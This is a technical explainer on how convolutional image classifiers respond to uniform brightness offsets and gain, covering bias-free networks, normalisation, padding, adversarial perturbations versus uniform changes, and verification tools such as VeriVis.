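The network's scores are equivariant under gain, meaning that they change in a matching, predictable way when the input does. Gain multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the highest score stays highest and the label is invariant, meaning that it does not change. The stated confidence does change in the many classifiers that turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Halving scores of 2 and 1, for example, lowers the higher probability from 73% to 62%. *Convolutional networks and learning invariant to homogeneous multiplicative scalings* (2015) paired such equivariant networks with a final stage whose output does not depend on the scale of the scores.

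The toy network has a bias, and a gain of just under 1.18 brings its margin to zero. If unit B's bias were 0, the network's margin would be −2.8 times the gain, so the label would be 2 at every gain, including a gain of 1, which leaves the picture unchanged. Removing biases keeps the label constant as the gain changes, but the network still has to learn weights that make the label correct without them.

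Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, tested whether networks can do so. They trained pairs of networks with and without biases on four datasets, using the same training configuration for both members of a pair, and multiplied the test inputs by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 | Without biases, every factor |
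|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 3.39 | 0.10 | 73.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 67.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 10.12 | 10.00 | 89.02 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 42.84 | 10.28 | 88.27 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten. Leaving out the biases lowered accuracy by 1.55 percentage points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on the other three datasets, a modest loss for complete invariance to the factor. The networks with biases lose accuracy at very different rates. At a factor of 0.25, the MNIST network lost about one point and the CIFAR-100 network nearly 48.

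Accuracy is close to chance at the smallest factors because, as a shrinks towards 0, the first-layer value az + (1 − a)b approaches b, whatever the picture contains. With nearly identical first-layer values, all pictures tend to get the label the network would give to an input of zeros. A network without biases gives every class a score of zero on that input. Geng and colleagues tested several well-known classifiers with biases on an input of zeros and found that each favoured certain classes.

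Multiplying an image by 0.25 makes an easily visible change, but people could probably still recognise most objects. At a factor of 0.001 they could not, because rounding to the 256 levels of an image file would leave a practically blank picture. The bias-free networks succeed at 0.001 only because software can store far finer differences than such a file can. Geng and colleagues did not test people at any factor, so the table cannot show where human accuracy would begin to drop.

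### Standardisation turns a gain into an offset

The perfectly constant accuracy of the bias-free networks also tells us that the factor must have multiplied the numbers entering the network directly. Darkening a photograph and then standardising it with fixed constants has a different effect:

(ax − μ) / σ = a (x − μ) / σ + (a − 1) μ / σ

where μ and σ are the fixed mean and standard deviation. The network receives the standardised picture multiplied by a, plus an offset of (a − 1)μ/σ. With the ImageNet constants, halving every pixel value produces offsets of −1.06 in red, −1.02 in green and −0.90 in blue. So to a network with standardised inputs, halving the pixel values means halving the contrast around the training mean and also darkening the red channel by about 62 levels, with slightly smaller amounts in the other two.

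Even a network without biases can therefore change its label when a photograph gets darker. If its inputs are standardised in this way, its label stays the same when a change stretches or squeezes the pixel values around 124 in red, 116 in green and 104 in blue. Some photo editors do something similar when the user moves the contrast slider, but too short an exposure changes the pixel values differently.

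The terms "contrast" and "brightness" can be misleading here. Geng and colleagues describe multiplying an image by a constant as changing its contrast, but on raw pixel values it also lowers the mean. Predicting what a network will do with a darkened photograph requires knowing where in the software the multiplication happened.

### Normalisation layers

Most modern image classifiers also contain normalisation layers, which standardise the numbers passing between the other layers. Whether these layers remove an offset and a gain depends on which data their mean and standard deviation are calculated from.

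The most common kind is batch normalisation. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that it works differently in training and testing. During training, the network processes pictures in small batches, and the layer computes each channel's mean and variance over all positions in all pictures of the batch. During testing, it instead uses stored estimates of these values, computed as running averages over the training set. In both modes, the layer then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β.

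In training mode, the layer would remove an offset shared by the whole batch. The offset raises a channel's output by cS at every position away from the borders, so it also raises the batch mean by cS, and subtracting the mean cancels it. If only one picture in a batch of 32 had the offset, the mean would rise by cS/32 and nearly all of the offset would remain.

In test mode the layer removes nothing. With μ and σ now standing for the stored mean and standard deviation, it computes

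γ (z − μ) / σ + β

with the same four numbers for every picture. This is a fixed affine map: it multiplies by one constant and adds another. A channel with a stored mean of 1.0 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5 turns an output of 1.2 into 0.4, taking γ as 1 and β as 0. If an offset raises the output to 1.5, the result is 1.0, so a shift of 0.3 has become a shift of 0.6. One could merge the layer into the filter before it by multiplying the filter's weights by γ/σ and adjusting its bias, and the formula for z' would apply to the merged filter unchanged. A gain picks up an extra term of γ(a − 1)μ/σ, just as it did in the standardisation of the pixels. For this reason Geng and colleagues had to do without batch normalisation in their bias-free networks.

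The stored values fit the training pictures, and later layers have learned weights that suit outputs with roughly the mean and spread those values produce. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the actual statistics inside a ResNet-50 differed from the stored ones on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of visible corruption, such as noise, blur and altered contrast. Within one kind of corruption, the size of the mismatch predicted the network's accuracy to within about 1 to 2 percentage points. Re-estimating the stored values from the corrupted pictures reduced the errors considerably, which suggests that the mismatch causes some of them.

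Instance normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from that picture alone. Placed directly after the first filters and before the ReLU, it removes an offset c and a positive gain a together. Every output in the channel changes from z to az + cS + (1 − a)b, where S is the filter's weight sum and b is its bias. The channel's mean changes in the same way and its standard deviation is multiplied by a, so normalising gives the original result for any S and b. Benz and colleagues note that researchers introduced this kind of layer to discard a picture's individual contrast when transferring the style of one image to another. The cancellation fails if a ReLU comes first, because it may have set some outputs to zero in one version of the picture and not in the other.

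Layer normalisation also uses a single picture's statistics, but it pools different channels, so it removes the offset only partly. Suppose one filter's weights sum to 0 and another's sum to 2. An offset of 0.1 adds nothing to the first filter's output and 0.2 to the second's. This raises their shared mean by 0.1, so subtracting the mean leaves a shift of −0.1 in the first channel and 0.1 in the second. Group normalisation, which pools channels in smaller sets, has the same problem within each set.

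Schneider and colleagues' comparison of network types offers little evidence that this partial removal helps. On ImageNet-C, where a lower score means fewer errors relative to an older network, ResNet-50 scored 76.7 with ordinary batch normalisation and 72.4 with group normalisation. But a version trained without normalisation layers, using the Fixup method, scored 72.0. Its advantage cannot come from removing offsets, because it has no layer that removes them. The score also averages over many corruptions unrelated to brightness or contrast.

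Normalising the entire input by its own mean and standard deviation, before the first layer, avoids the difficulty of unequal weight sums. The two-pixel picture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so 0.4 and 0.6 become −1 and 1. Any positive gain and any offset lead to the same −1 and 1, provided that no value clips. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, use this step in networks that remove noise from pictures. Those networks should return a brighter picture when they receive a brighter one, so the method restores the original mean and standard deviation at the end. In symbols, with **1** for a picture in which every value is 1, the requirement is

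f(ay + b**1**) = a f(y) + b**1**

where b is now the offset and not a bias. They prove that a function meets this requirement only if it can take the form of normalising, processing and restoring. A classifier has no need to restore anything, because its label should stay the same.

Saied and Fleuret also point out that layer normalisation and softmax attention, two standard parts of the networks called transformers, do not satisfy the equation. When every number in a list receives the same gain and offset, layer normalisation returns the same output as it would without them, but the equation requires the output to change. Inside a network, where different channels have received different shifts, the output does change, but not in the way the equation requires. Layer normalisation does not preserve the uniform change in either case, so knowing that a network contains normalisation layers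 is not enough to predict how its label will respond.

### Borders, clipping and gamma

The results so far about weight sums apply only where the filter lies entirely inside the picture. At the edges, part of the filter extends past the picture, and networks usually fill the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding. The offset is not added to those zeros, so Cotogni and Cusano rule out zero padding in their networks and recommend padding with values from the picture itself, such as copies of its outermost pixels.

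A filter that ignores uniform brightness inside a picture can still respond to it at the border, where some of its weights fall on the padding. On a plain grey picture with the value 0.5, the filter with weights of −1 and 1 gives 0 inside the picture. At the left border, with one zero of padding, it gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and adding an offset of 0.1 to the picture raises this to 0.6. The offset is multiplied by the sum of only the weights that fall on the picture, which is 1 at this border.

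When the software standardises the pixel values first, a padded zero represents the training mean, a medium grey, so the padding surrounds the photograph with grey. A photograph whose borders are close to that grey produces hardly any response there, but darkening it creates an artificial edge on all four sides. The bias-compensation result also no longer holds exactly, because the correction required at the border differs from the one required in the middle, and each filter has only one bias.

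In the first layer, the affected area is small. A 3 by 3 filter applied at every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture overlaps the padding at 892 of 50,176 positions, or 1.8%. Later layers work on much smaller grids. ResNet-50's final grid is 7 by 7, where a 3 by 3 filter overlaps the padding at 24 of 49 positions, or nearly half. These layers also add their own zeros around the grid, so any shift that reaches them changes the difference between the values at the grid's edge and the zeros next to them.

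Clipping also breaks the arithmetic, because the file can't hold values above 1. An offset of 0.5 would turn 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.9 and 1.1, but the 1.1 is stored as 1. Unit A's output then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though its weights sum to zero, and no change of bias can restore the lost differences in every picture. A large offset therefore makes the pictures harder to classify, for people as well as for networks.

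A gamma change is not affine, even without clipping. In the toy network, a gamma of 0.5 turns the pixel values into about 0.63 and 0.77. Unit A drops to 0.14, unit B rises to 0.31, and the label changes to 2. Within a small patch of similar tones, a gamma change acts roughly like a gain plus an offset, but the gain differs from patch to patch. With a gamma of 0.5, a faint edge in an area around 0.2 gets about 12% stronger, while one in an area around 0.8 gets about 44% weaker. Normalising the whole picture cannot undo this because it applies the same gain and offset to every tone.

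Some non-uniform effects become uniform in a suitable encoding. When pixel values are proportional to light, changing the strength or colour of the lamp multiplies each channel by a constant. Cotogni and Cusano take the logarithm of these values, which turns the multiplication into an addition. They then constrain the network's weights to sum to 1, rather than 0, within each colour group, so that the offset passes through the network and raises all the final scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels.

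### Why weight sums are not zero after training

Ordinary training adjusts weights only to reduce errors on the training pictures, and a filter whose weights don't sum to zero may cause no errors there. If we write each pixel value under a filter as a typical brightness m plus a deviation d, the filter's output is w · d + Sm + b, where w is the filter's weights, S is their sum and b is the bias. If every training picture had the same brightness, training could only determine the total Sm + b, not how much of it came from S. In the toy network m is 0.5, so unit B's weight sum of 2 and bias of −1.1 contribute 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1. A unit with a weight sum of 0 and a bias of −0.1 would contribute the same amount. The two contributions would differ only if the brightness changed.

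Training pictures vary in brightness, which pushes the weight sums somewhat toward zero, but only over the range of brightness that the pictures cover. Training can also push the sums away from zero, because a network may use brightness as a cue to the class.

Measurements suggest that the first layers of trained networks still respond to uniform areas, but only weakly. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) describes patches of training images as mixtures of basic patterns, ranging from nearly uniform areas to fine stripes, and computes how strongly a network's first-layer filters respond to each pattern on average. For a perfectly uniform pattern, this response is the typical size of the filters' weight sums, divided by a constant. Before training, with random weights, the filters respond about equally to all patterns. After training, they respond most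 to patterns of intermediate fineness and much less to the coarsest and finest ones. Networks trained from different random weights had almost identical response profiles, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

Chowers and Weiss tested whether networks respond weakly to uniform areas because this helps them recognise objects in changing light. They trained networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, so that no feature of the lighting could be more useful than any other, and obtained nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. They also froze the first layer of several networks at its random initial weights and trained only the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deep networks did as well with the frozen filters as with learned ones. Random weights almost never sum to zero, so high accuracy on ordinary test pictures does not require weight sums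 of zero. This second experiment did not include brightened pictures, on which the two kinds of network might have differed.

Their own explanation comes from the training procedure. For a simplified network without ReLUs, they derived a formula for the response to each pattern after t training steps. Up to a constant, it is

(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ

where λ is the strength of the pattern in the training patches and η is the size of each training step. For a small enough step size, the formula approaches 1/λ as training continues. Brightness varies more than anything else between patches of natural images, so λ is largest for the nearly uniform pattern and the response to it ends up small. It would be zero only if λ were infinite. If the uniform pattern were 20 times as strong as some fine pattern, the filters would eventually respond to it a twentieth as strongly.

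The formula assumes that the labels are unrelated to the strength of any single pattern, and it leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real network. Its predictions still correlated at about 0.9 with the profiles of networks trained on ImageNet. That result supports the general shape of the profile more than the exact response at its uniform end. Because the profile averages over all filters in the layer, it can be low even when a few filters have large weight sums.

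In other work on trained filters, the sum of a filter's weights evidently depends on the task and the design of the network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that the first layer probably filters out patches without edges, because its filters resemble small striped edge detectors. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) measured the response to a constant input for a set of typical filters from networks in which each filter acts on a single channel. Two of these filters look like smoothing filters, whose weights should sum to about 1, but their response to a constant was very close to 0. By contrast, *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) reports filters that are positive on average in the first nine hidden layers of networks with 12 layers. Those networks had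 learned an artificial task that rewards averaging over neighbouring positions, so positive weights are the natural solution.

Even if the weights of every first-layer filter summed to zero, later layers would still receive inputs with a non-zero average. An edge filter's positive and negative outputs may cancel over the whole picture, but the ReLU keeps only the positive ones. *DC is all you need* (2024) describes this in signal-processing terms as the ReLU adding a constant component to the signal. That component grows with the picture's contrast, so a gain changes the average input to the second layer even where an offset does not. The second layer's weight sums and biases then determine how that change affects its outputs.

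## How a uniform change differs from an adversarial perturbation

An attacker searches for an adversarial perturbation that will fool a particular network, whereas a uniform change such as an offset or a gain can come from a passing cloud, a camera setting or an editing program. Both can turn a correct label into a wrong one, but the error rate measured under one is a poor predictor of the error rate under the other.

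To construct an adversarial perturbation, an attacker either uses the network's weights to compute how its error depends on each pixel value, or feeds it many trial pictures and observes the labels it returns. Darkening a photograph requires neither. The attacker can also change each of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture separately, while a uniform offset has only one adjustable number and an offset with a gain has two. If each value may move by up to 2 grey levels in whole steps, there are 5^150,528 possible changes, a number with more than 105,000 digits, and only five of them are uniform offsets (counting zero).

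An attacker normally computes a new pattern for each picture, whereas an offset of 10 is the same for every picture. Accuracy on pictures that are all 10 levels lighter, the kind of average that the next section reports, therefore measures how often the network is right under that one change. Accuracy under attack is the share of pictures for which the attacker's search found no error anywhere in the allowed range.

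### The linear calculation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the power of such attacks with a single weighted sum. Take a score w · x and let each pixel value change by at most ε. A change of dᵢ in the i-th value moves the score by wᵢdᵢ. The attacker gets the largest total by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the terms then have the same sign, and the score moves by

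ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight. An offset of ε moves the score by εS, where S is the weight sum, so positive and negative weights partly cancel.

In the made-up four-pixel classifier, a uniform change moves the scores almost as much as an adversarial perturbation. The label depends on the cat score minus the dog score, and the pixels' weights in that difference are −0.1, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.1. The weights add up to −0.8, and their absolute values add up to 1.0. Adding 10 to every pixel therefore moves the score difference by 8, while the best attack that changes each pixel by at most 10 moves it by 10.

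The gap can grow with the number of pixels. Suppose that all n weights have the same size m and that their signs are random and independent. The attack still moves the score by εmn. The sum of the weights, however, behaves like a random walk of n steps of length m, whose typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is m√n, so the offset typically moves the score by εm√n. The attack is therefore √n times as strong as the offset, or about 388 times for 150,528 pixel values.

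Random signs are only one possibility. The table uses weights of size 0.001 and a limit of 2 grey levels, or 0.0078 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Signs of the 150,528 weights | Change from the best attack | Typical change from an offset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | 1.18 | 0.003 | 388 |
| Random, but shared within blocks of 8 by 8 points and three channels | 1.18 | 0.042 | 28 |
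| 51% positive, 49% negative | 1.18 | 0.024 | 50 |
| All positive | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1 |

In the third row, the weights have a small non-zero average of 0.02m, so they sum to 0.02mn. Both this sum and the attack's effect grow in proportion to n, so the ratio stays at 50 however many pixels the picture has. If all the weights have the same sign, the offset is the best attack.

These ratios also help explain why an offset that changes a label is usually visible. To match an attack limited to 2 levels, an offset would need to be about 776 levels in the first row, which is about three times the full range of pixel values. In the third row it would need to be 100 levels, which is within the range but plainly visible.

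An offset also differs from random noise. If each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by εm√n, whatever the signs of the weights. An offset is no more effective than noise of the same size per pixel when the weights have random signs, but it is nearly eight times as effective when 51% of them share a sign. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum, which makes it a poor substitute for an attack in training. They trained a network on handwritten digits with noise of ±0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is plainly visible. The network still mislabelled 86.2% of digits altered by an attack of the same size, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

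The fast gradient sign method attacks a deep network by using the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists the rates at which the network's error rises as each pixel value rises. The method moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. A step of about one grey level was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. People probably can't detect a change that small, since it is about half the size at which the median participant in the online study of pixel norms noticed an attack pattern on the macaw. Adding the same small offset to every pixel value changes the same network's error by roughly the offset times the sum of the gradient's entries, which replaces the sum of the weights.

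### Objections to the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w · x also grows in proportion to n if the pixel values and weights keep the same distribution. A larger picture lets the attacker change the score more, but the ratio of that change to the score stays the same.

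One test of whether more pixels help an attacker used a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, first at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attack needed a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. Per pixel, that is a root-mean-square change of about 42 grey levels on the small digits and 40 on the large ones. Having 50 times as many pixels therefore did not noticeably help the attacker, and the perturbations were easy to see at both sizes.

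This is a good objection to the claim that many dimensions by themselves make networks fragile. It does not affect the comparison between an attack and an offset on the same picture, because both start from the same original score. But the enlarged digits show that the ratio of 388 is not a general rule about picture size. Enlarging a smooth pattern of weights repeats each weight many times, so the sum of the weights and the sum of their absolute values grow by the same factor, and the ratio between attack and offset stays the same.

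Another of Tanay and Griffin's experiments shows that linear classifiers can also be free of adversarial examples. In every picture the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier has weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. A picture from the black class reaches the decision boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and people would also place that picture between the two classes. A uniform offset is practically the best attack on this classifier, since nearly all the weights that matter have the same sign. However, it does not expose a mistake, because brightness defines the classes.

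Their explanation is that a boundary can separate the training pictures well and still lie very close to them if it tilts along a direction in which those pictures hardly vary. Overall brightness varies a great deal between photographs, so if this explanation is right, the boundary should be unlikely to tilt along that direction. That would fit the weak response to uniform areas that Chowers and Weiss found in trained first layers.

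Another objection to the linear account is that the network is not exactly linear around a picture. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many of them lie along a straight line from a picture. A line in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction, and the altered picture usually lay on a different piece from the original. The paper takes this to falsify the linear account. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the network's output along the line can still be almost straight if the pieces have nearly equal slopes, so counting pieces does not show whether the linear calculation is a useful approximation.

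### Searches over a few numbers

Some attacks search among changes as simple as an offset. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed the colours of small photographs from CIFAR-10. They described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). They shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the value unchanged. If the network still gave the right label, they tried again with new random shifts, up to 1,000 times. The limit on the saturation shift started at zero and grew with each trial.

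| Network | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a standard network | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist small adversarial perturbations | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted pictures too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The search varied only two numbers and did not use the network's weights. It was so effective because it made repeated attempts. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on slightly more than 14% of the pictures. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success on every picture, 20 attempts would fool the network on 95% of them. This is only an illustration, because some pictures fail more easily than others, but it shows how a moderate error rate for one random change can become almost complete failure when someone can pick the worst of many changes.

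The colour shifts are plainly visible. Hosseini and Poovendran consider them harmless to recognition because people rely more on shape than on colour. Their sample pictures support this, but they did not measure people's accuracy. Keeping the value fixed does not keep the luminance fixed. Pure green and pure blue have the same value, but the green has about ten times the luminance of the blue. A hue shift can therefore change the pattern of light and dark in a colourful picture, whereas an offset without clipping largely preserves it.

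Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, criticise Hosseini and Poovendran's pictures as easy to tell from real ones and their method as unsuitable for more complex datasets. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues used a network that colours black-and-white photographs, and searched for colour hints that would make it produce colours that mislead a classifier. On ImageNet, more than 99% of these attacks produced the intended wrong label. In one example, turning a grey road blue changed the label from "car" to "tench", a fish, although the car was still obvious. In their user studies, people judged the pictures more natural than those from other attacks, but this does not show that people recognised the objects equally well. The colours change by different amounts in different places, so this attack is much further from a uniform change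 than Hosseini and Poovendran's.

The testing tool in *DeepXplore* (2017) searches over brightness alone. It starts with a picture that three networks label alike and adds the same amount to every pixel value, or subtracts it, until one network disagrees with the others. Its goal is mainly to lower one network's confidence in the shared label while the other two keep theirs. To choose between brightening and darkening, the tool computes the gradient of this goal and averages it over all the pixel values. It brightens the picture if the average is positive and darkens it if the average is negative. This average times the number of pixel values is the rate at which a uniform offset changes the goal, so the tool is using the equivalent of a weight sum.

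*DeepXplore* started each run from 2,000 ImageNet test pictures and found 1,969 disagreements for VGG-16, 1,976 for VGG-19 and 1,996 for ResNet-50. On handwritten digits, the counts for three smaller networks ranged from 827 to 1,968. These figures count pictures on which the networks disagree, and nobody checked which label was right, so they are not error rates. The brightness rule limits the total offset only by keeping pixel values within the range of the file. A picture can therefore become almost white, and three networks may well disagree about it. Some of the changes leave the picture recognizable, but others may not.

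Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, describe a brightness attack that does have a limit. It begins with a random offset δ inside a chosen interval and repeats the step

δ → clip(δ + α · sign(∂J/∂δ))

where J is the network's error, α is the size of the step and clip moves δ back to the nearest end of the interval if it has left it. Their contrast attack does the same with a factor that multiplies every pixel value. Each attack adjusts a single number but needs the weights to compute the derivative.

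A search over the lighting of a scene can vary a few more numbers. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on about half a million computer-rendered pictures of objects in 11 categories, lit by one to four lamps. Eleven numbers describe each lamp: two for its size and three each for its position, the point it faces and its colour. An evolutionary search started from a picture that the network labelled correctly, tried slightly different lighting, and built on the attempts that came closest to causing an error. For a ResNet-18, the search found lighting that caused an error for 42% of the pictures, changing the lighting parameters by an average of 6.52% of their range. Across seven networks, the share of pictures with an error was between 25% and 65%.

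The altered lighting stayed inside the range that the networks had seen in training, so no covariate shift is needed to explain these errors. The networks were not very accurate, at 75% for the ResNet-18 and 58% for the one with the share of 65%, and they presumably labelled many pictures correctly by only a small margin. Madan and colleagues also standardised each picture by its own mean and standard deviation, so the errors must have come from something other than a plain offset or gain without clipping, such as shadows, shading or the colour of the light. A small change in the lighting parameters can be visible, for instance if it moves a shadow. It probably leaves most objects recognisable, but the distance between parameters does not measure recognisability.

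### Where the line falls

A brightness value is an adversarial perturbation if someone chose it because the network fails on it, even if they found it by trying a few values one after another. Choosing values this way changes what the error rate measures. Suppose a network mislabels each picture at 20 of 200 brightness offsets, with a different 20 for each picture. Its average accuracy over all offsets is 90%, but an attacker who can choose the offset separately for each picture reduces accuracy to zero with the same network and the same 200 versions of each picture.

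The same altered picture can be adversarial or not, depending on how it was produced. In the two-pixel network described earlier, an offset of about 0.083 is enough to reach the decision boundary. An attacker who could change the two pixels independently, and wanted to keep the larger change as small as possible, would choose exactly this offset. Opening a window blind might produce the same picture by accident, and that picture would not be adversarial, even though the network would treat it identically.

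For interpreting results, a change counts as adversarial if the network's errors influenced how it was chosen, even if the motive is harmless and a natural process could have produced the picture. An engineer looking for failures before a product is released may run the same search as an attacker, and a brightened photograph is natural whether or not the brightness was chosen to cause an error. An error found by such a search shows that errors are possible. Estimating how often they will occur in use requires changes chosen without regard to the network, in roughly the proportions in which those changes will occur.

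Some cases fall between the two. A researcher might apply 100 different offsets to a whole test set and report only the one with the lowest accuracy. That offset is also selected for its effect on the network, but it is the same for thousands of pictures, so accuracy will usually fall much less than if each picture had its own worst offset. Reporting accuracy at all 100 offsets avoids the selection.

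### A constant offset on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training replaces the training pictures with versions that an attack has altered within a fixed bound, so that the network learns to label those correctly as well. In a well-known version by Madry and colleagues, the bound was 0.3 per pixel, or about 77 grey levels, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10. The attack could have chosen any offset within the bound. A network that withstands every change of up to 0.3 per pixel must therefore also withstand an offset of 0.3, but it may not withstand an offset of 0.4.

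Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, tested such offsets on the networks that Madry and colleagues had published as a public challenge. They raised or lowered every pixel value in the test pictures by a constant, clipped the result to the valid range and measured accuracy at each offset. The test is closer to a measurement under a uniform change, because they did not choose a separate offset for each picture. However, they call it an attack, and they thought of it after looking at the MNIST network's filters.

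Of the 32 filters in the first layer, 29 were approximately zero everywhere. The other three each had a single non-zero weight, with values of 1.34, 0.86 and 0.60. A second network, trained independently, had the same pattern, with weights of 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52. A filter with one non-zero weight copies the picture with every pixel value multiplied by that weight. After the bias and the ReLU, the layer scales the pixel values and sets those below a threshold to zero.

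This is a sensible defence against the attack used in training. Suppose such a filter has a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.3 (made-up numbers). The blank background of a digit has the value 0, so if an attacker can raise it by no more than 0.3, the filter's output there stays at zero. Full ink has the value 1 and still produces an output of 0.7.

The linear calculation shows how adversarial training can make a filter less exposed to attack but more sensitive to a uniform offset. An attack limited to ε can move a filter's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for a filter with a single weight of 1 and 2 for an edge filter with weights of −1 and 1, so the attack can move the edge filter's output twice as far. But a uniform offset cancels out in the edge filter, while the single-weight filter passes it on in full. Adversarial training favours small absolute weights,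 as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for a simple linear classifier, but it does not specifically favour weights that cancel. With the made-up filter, an offset of 0.4 produces an output of 0.1 at every point of the background, which the later layers did not receive during training.

Galloway and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to a constant offset than networks without this training, and they call this a blind spot. They plot the accuracies but don't give exact values. Some of the offsets they tested were larger than 0.3, which required disabling a check in the challenge's software. Failures beyond 0.3 don't contradict any claim Madry and colleagues had made, but they do show that resistance to a bounded attack need not extend to a larger but much simpler change.

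Such changes are visible. Galloway and colleagues say that people can easily read digits on a clean, uniform background even if it differs little from the ink. They did not test this, but it is very plausible for moderate offsets. At the extremes, clipping would erase the digit for both people and networks. For CIFAR-10, the bound is so narrow that ordinary changes in lighting often exceed it. Adding 8 levels to a middle grey of 128 raises its luminance by about 14%, and a change in the weather can raise it much more.

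The colour-shift results offer some support from a different kind of change. Hosseini and Poovendran also tested the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, and its accuracy under the search was hardly better than that of the ordinary VGG16. But they chose the shifts separately for each picture, and they changed hue and saturation rather than brightness, so this is not a replication of the offset test.

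### Scanning every brightness and proving a range safe

An offset is a single number, so a tester can try every offset in a range. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this with a tool called VeriVis. Files store only whole numbers, so fractional offsets produce no additional pictures. Gains also produce a limited number of different pictures, because a stored value changes only when the product crosses a rounding point. VeriVis checks about 200 offsets from −100 to 100 and up to 32,512 gains from 0.5 to 2. If the label never changes, the scan proves that no offset or gain in the tested range changes it for that picture. On VGG-19, scanning one picture took 5 seconds for the offsets and just under four minutes for the gains.

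Few pictures are likely to qualify for the guarantee over such wide ranges. On ten ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 failed the test at an average of 43 of the roughly 200 offsets, and Xception, the best of six networks, failed at 21.6. They failed at an average of 8,596 and 3,219 gains respectively, about a quarter and a tenth of those checked. Five commercial image-recognition services failed at between 25 and 100 offsets. Ten pictures are a very small sample, and the ranges include large changes. An offset of 100 is easy to see and clips every value above 155. People could still recognise many of the objects, but some of the failures may come from pictures that had lost important detail.

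When VeriVis blurred a picture, errors tended to begin at a certain strength and continue at higher strengths. For brightness, *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* reports no obvious pattern in which offsets caused errors, so a tester who checks only the two ends of a range can miss errors in the middle.

A gradient-based search can also miss failing offsets. In the same study, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many as a gradient-based search over brightness. The comparison somewhat favours VeriVis's full scan, because an attacker needs only one failing offset per picture and has no reason to list the others. Still, if an attack like the one Sun and colleagues describe finds no error, there may be one at an offset it never tried.

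Scanning takes much longer when changes are combined. Checking each of the 200 offsets with each of the 32,512 gains would require testing 6.5 million versions of one picture. That would take about 11 hours at 5.9 milliseconds per version, VGG-19's speed in the fastest setting. A coarser grid takes less time but proves nothing about the values between its points, unless we know something about how the network behaves there.

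A certificate is a proof that covers these gaps. For the two-pixel network, the formula for the margin already proves that the label is 1 for every whole-number offset from −102 to 21 grey levels. At −102, the darker pixel reaches black.

Large networks have too many pieces to work through by hand. Programs called verifiers can compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output, but most assume that every pixel value may change independently by a small amount. To cover an offset of 50 levels, they would have to let each pixel value change by that much, and the bounds would become useless. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) solves this by placing extra layers in front of the network. For a change in brightness, the extended network takes the offset as its input, and the added layer computes the brightened picture from it. The verifier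 then has to consider a range for only one number instead of 150,528. The same construction covers contrast, hue and saturation, and it works with any verifier of the usual kind.

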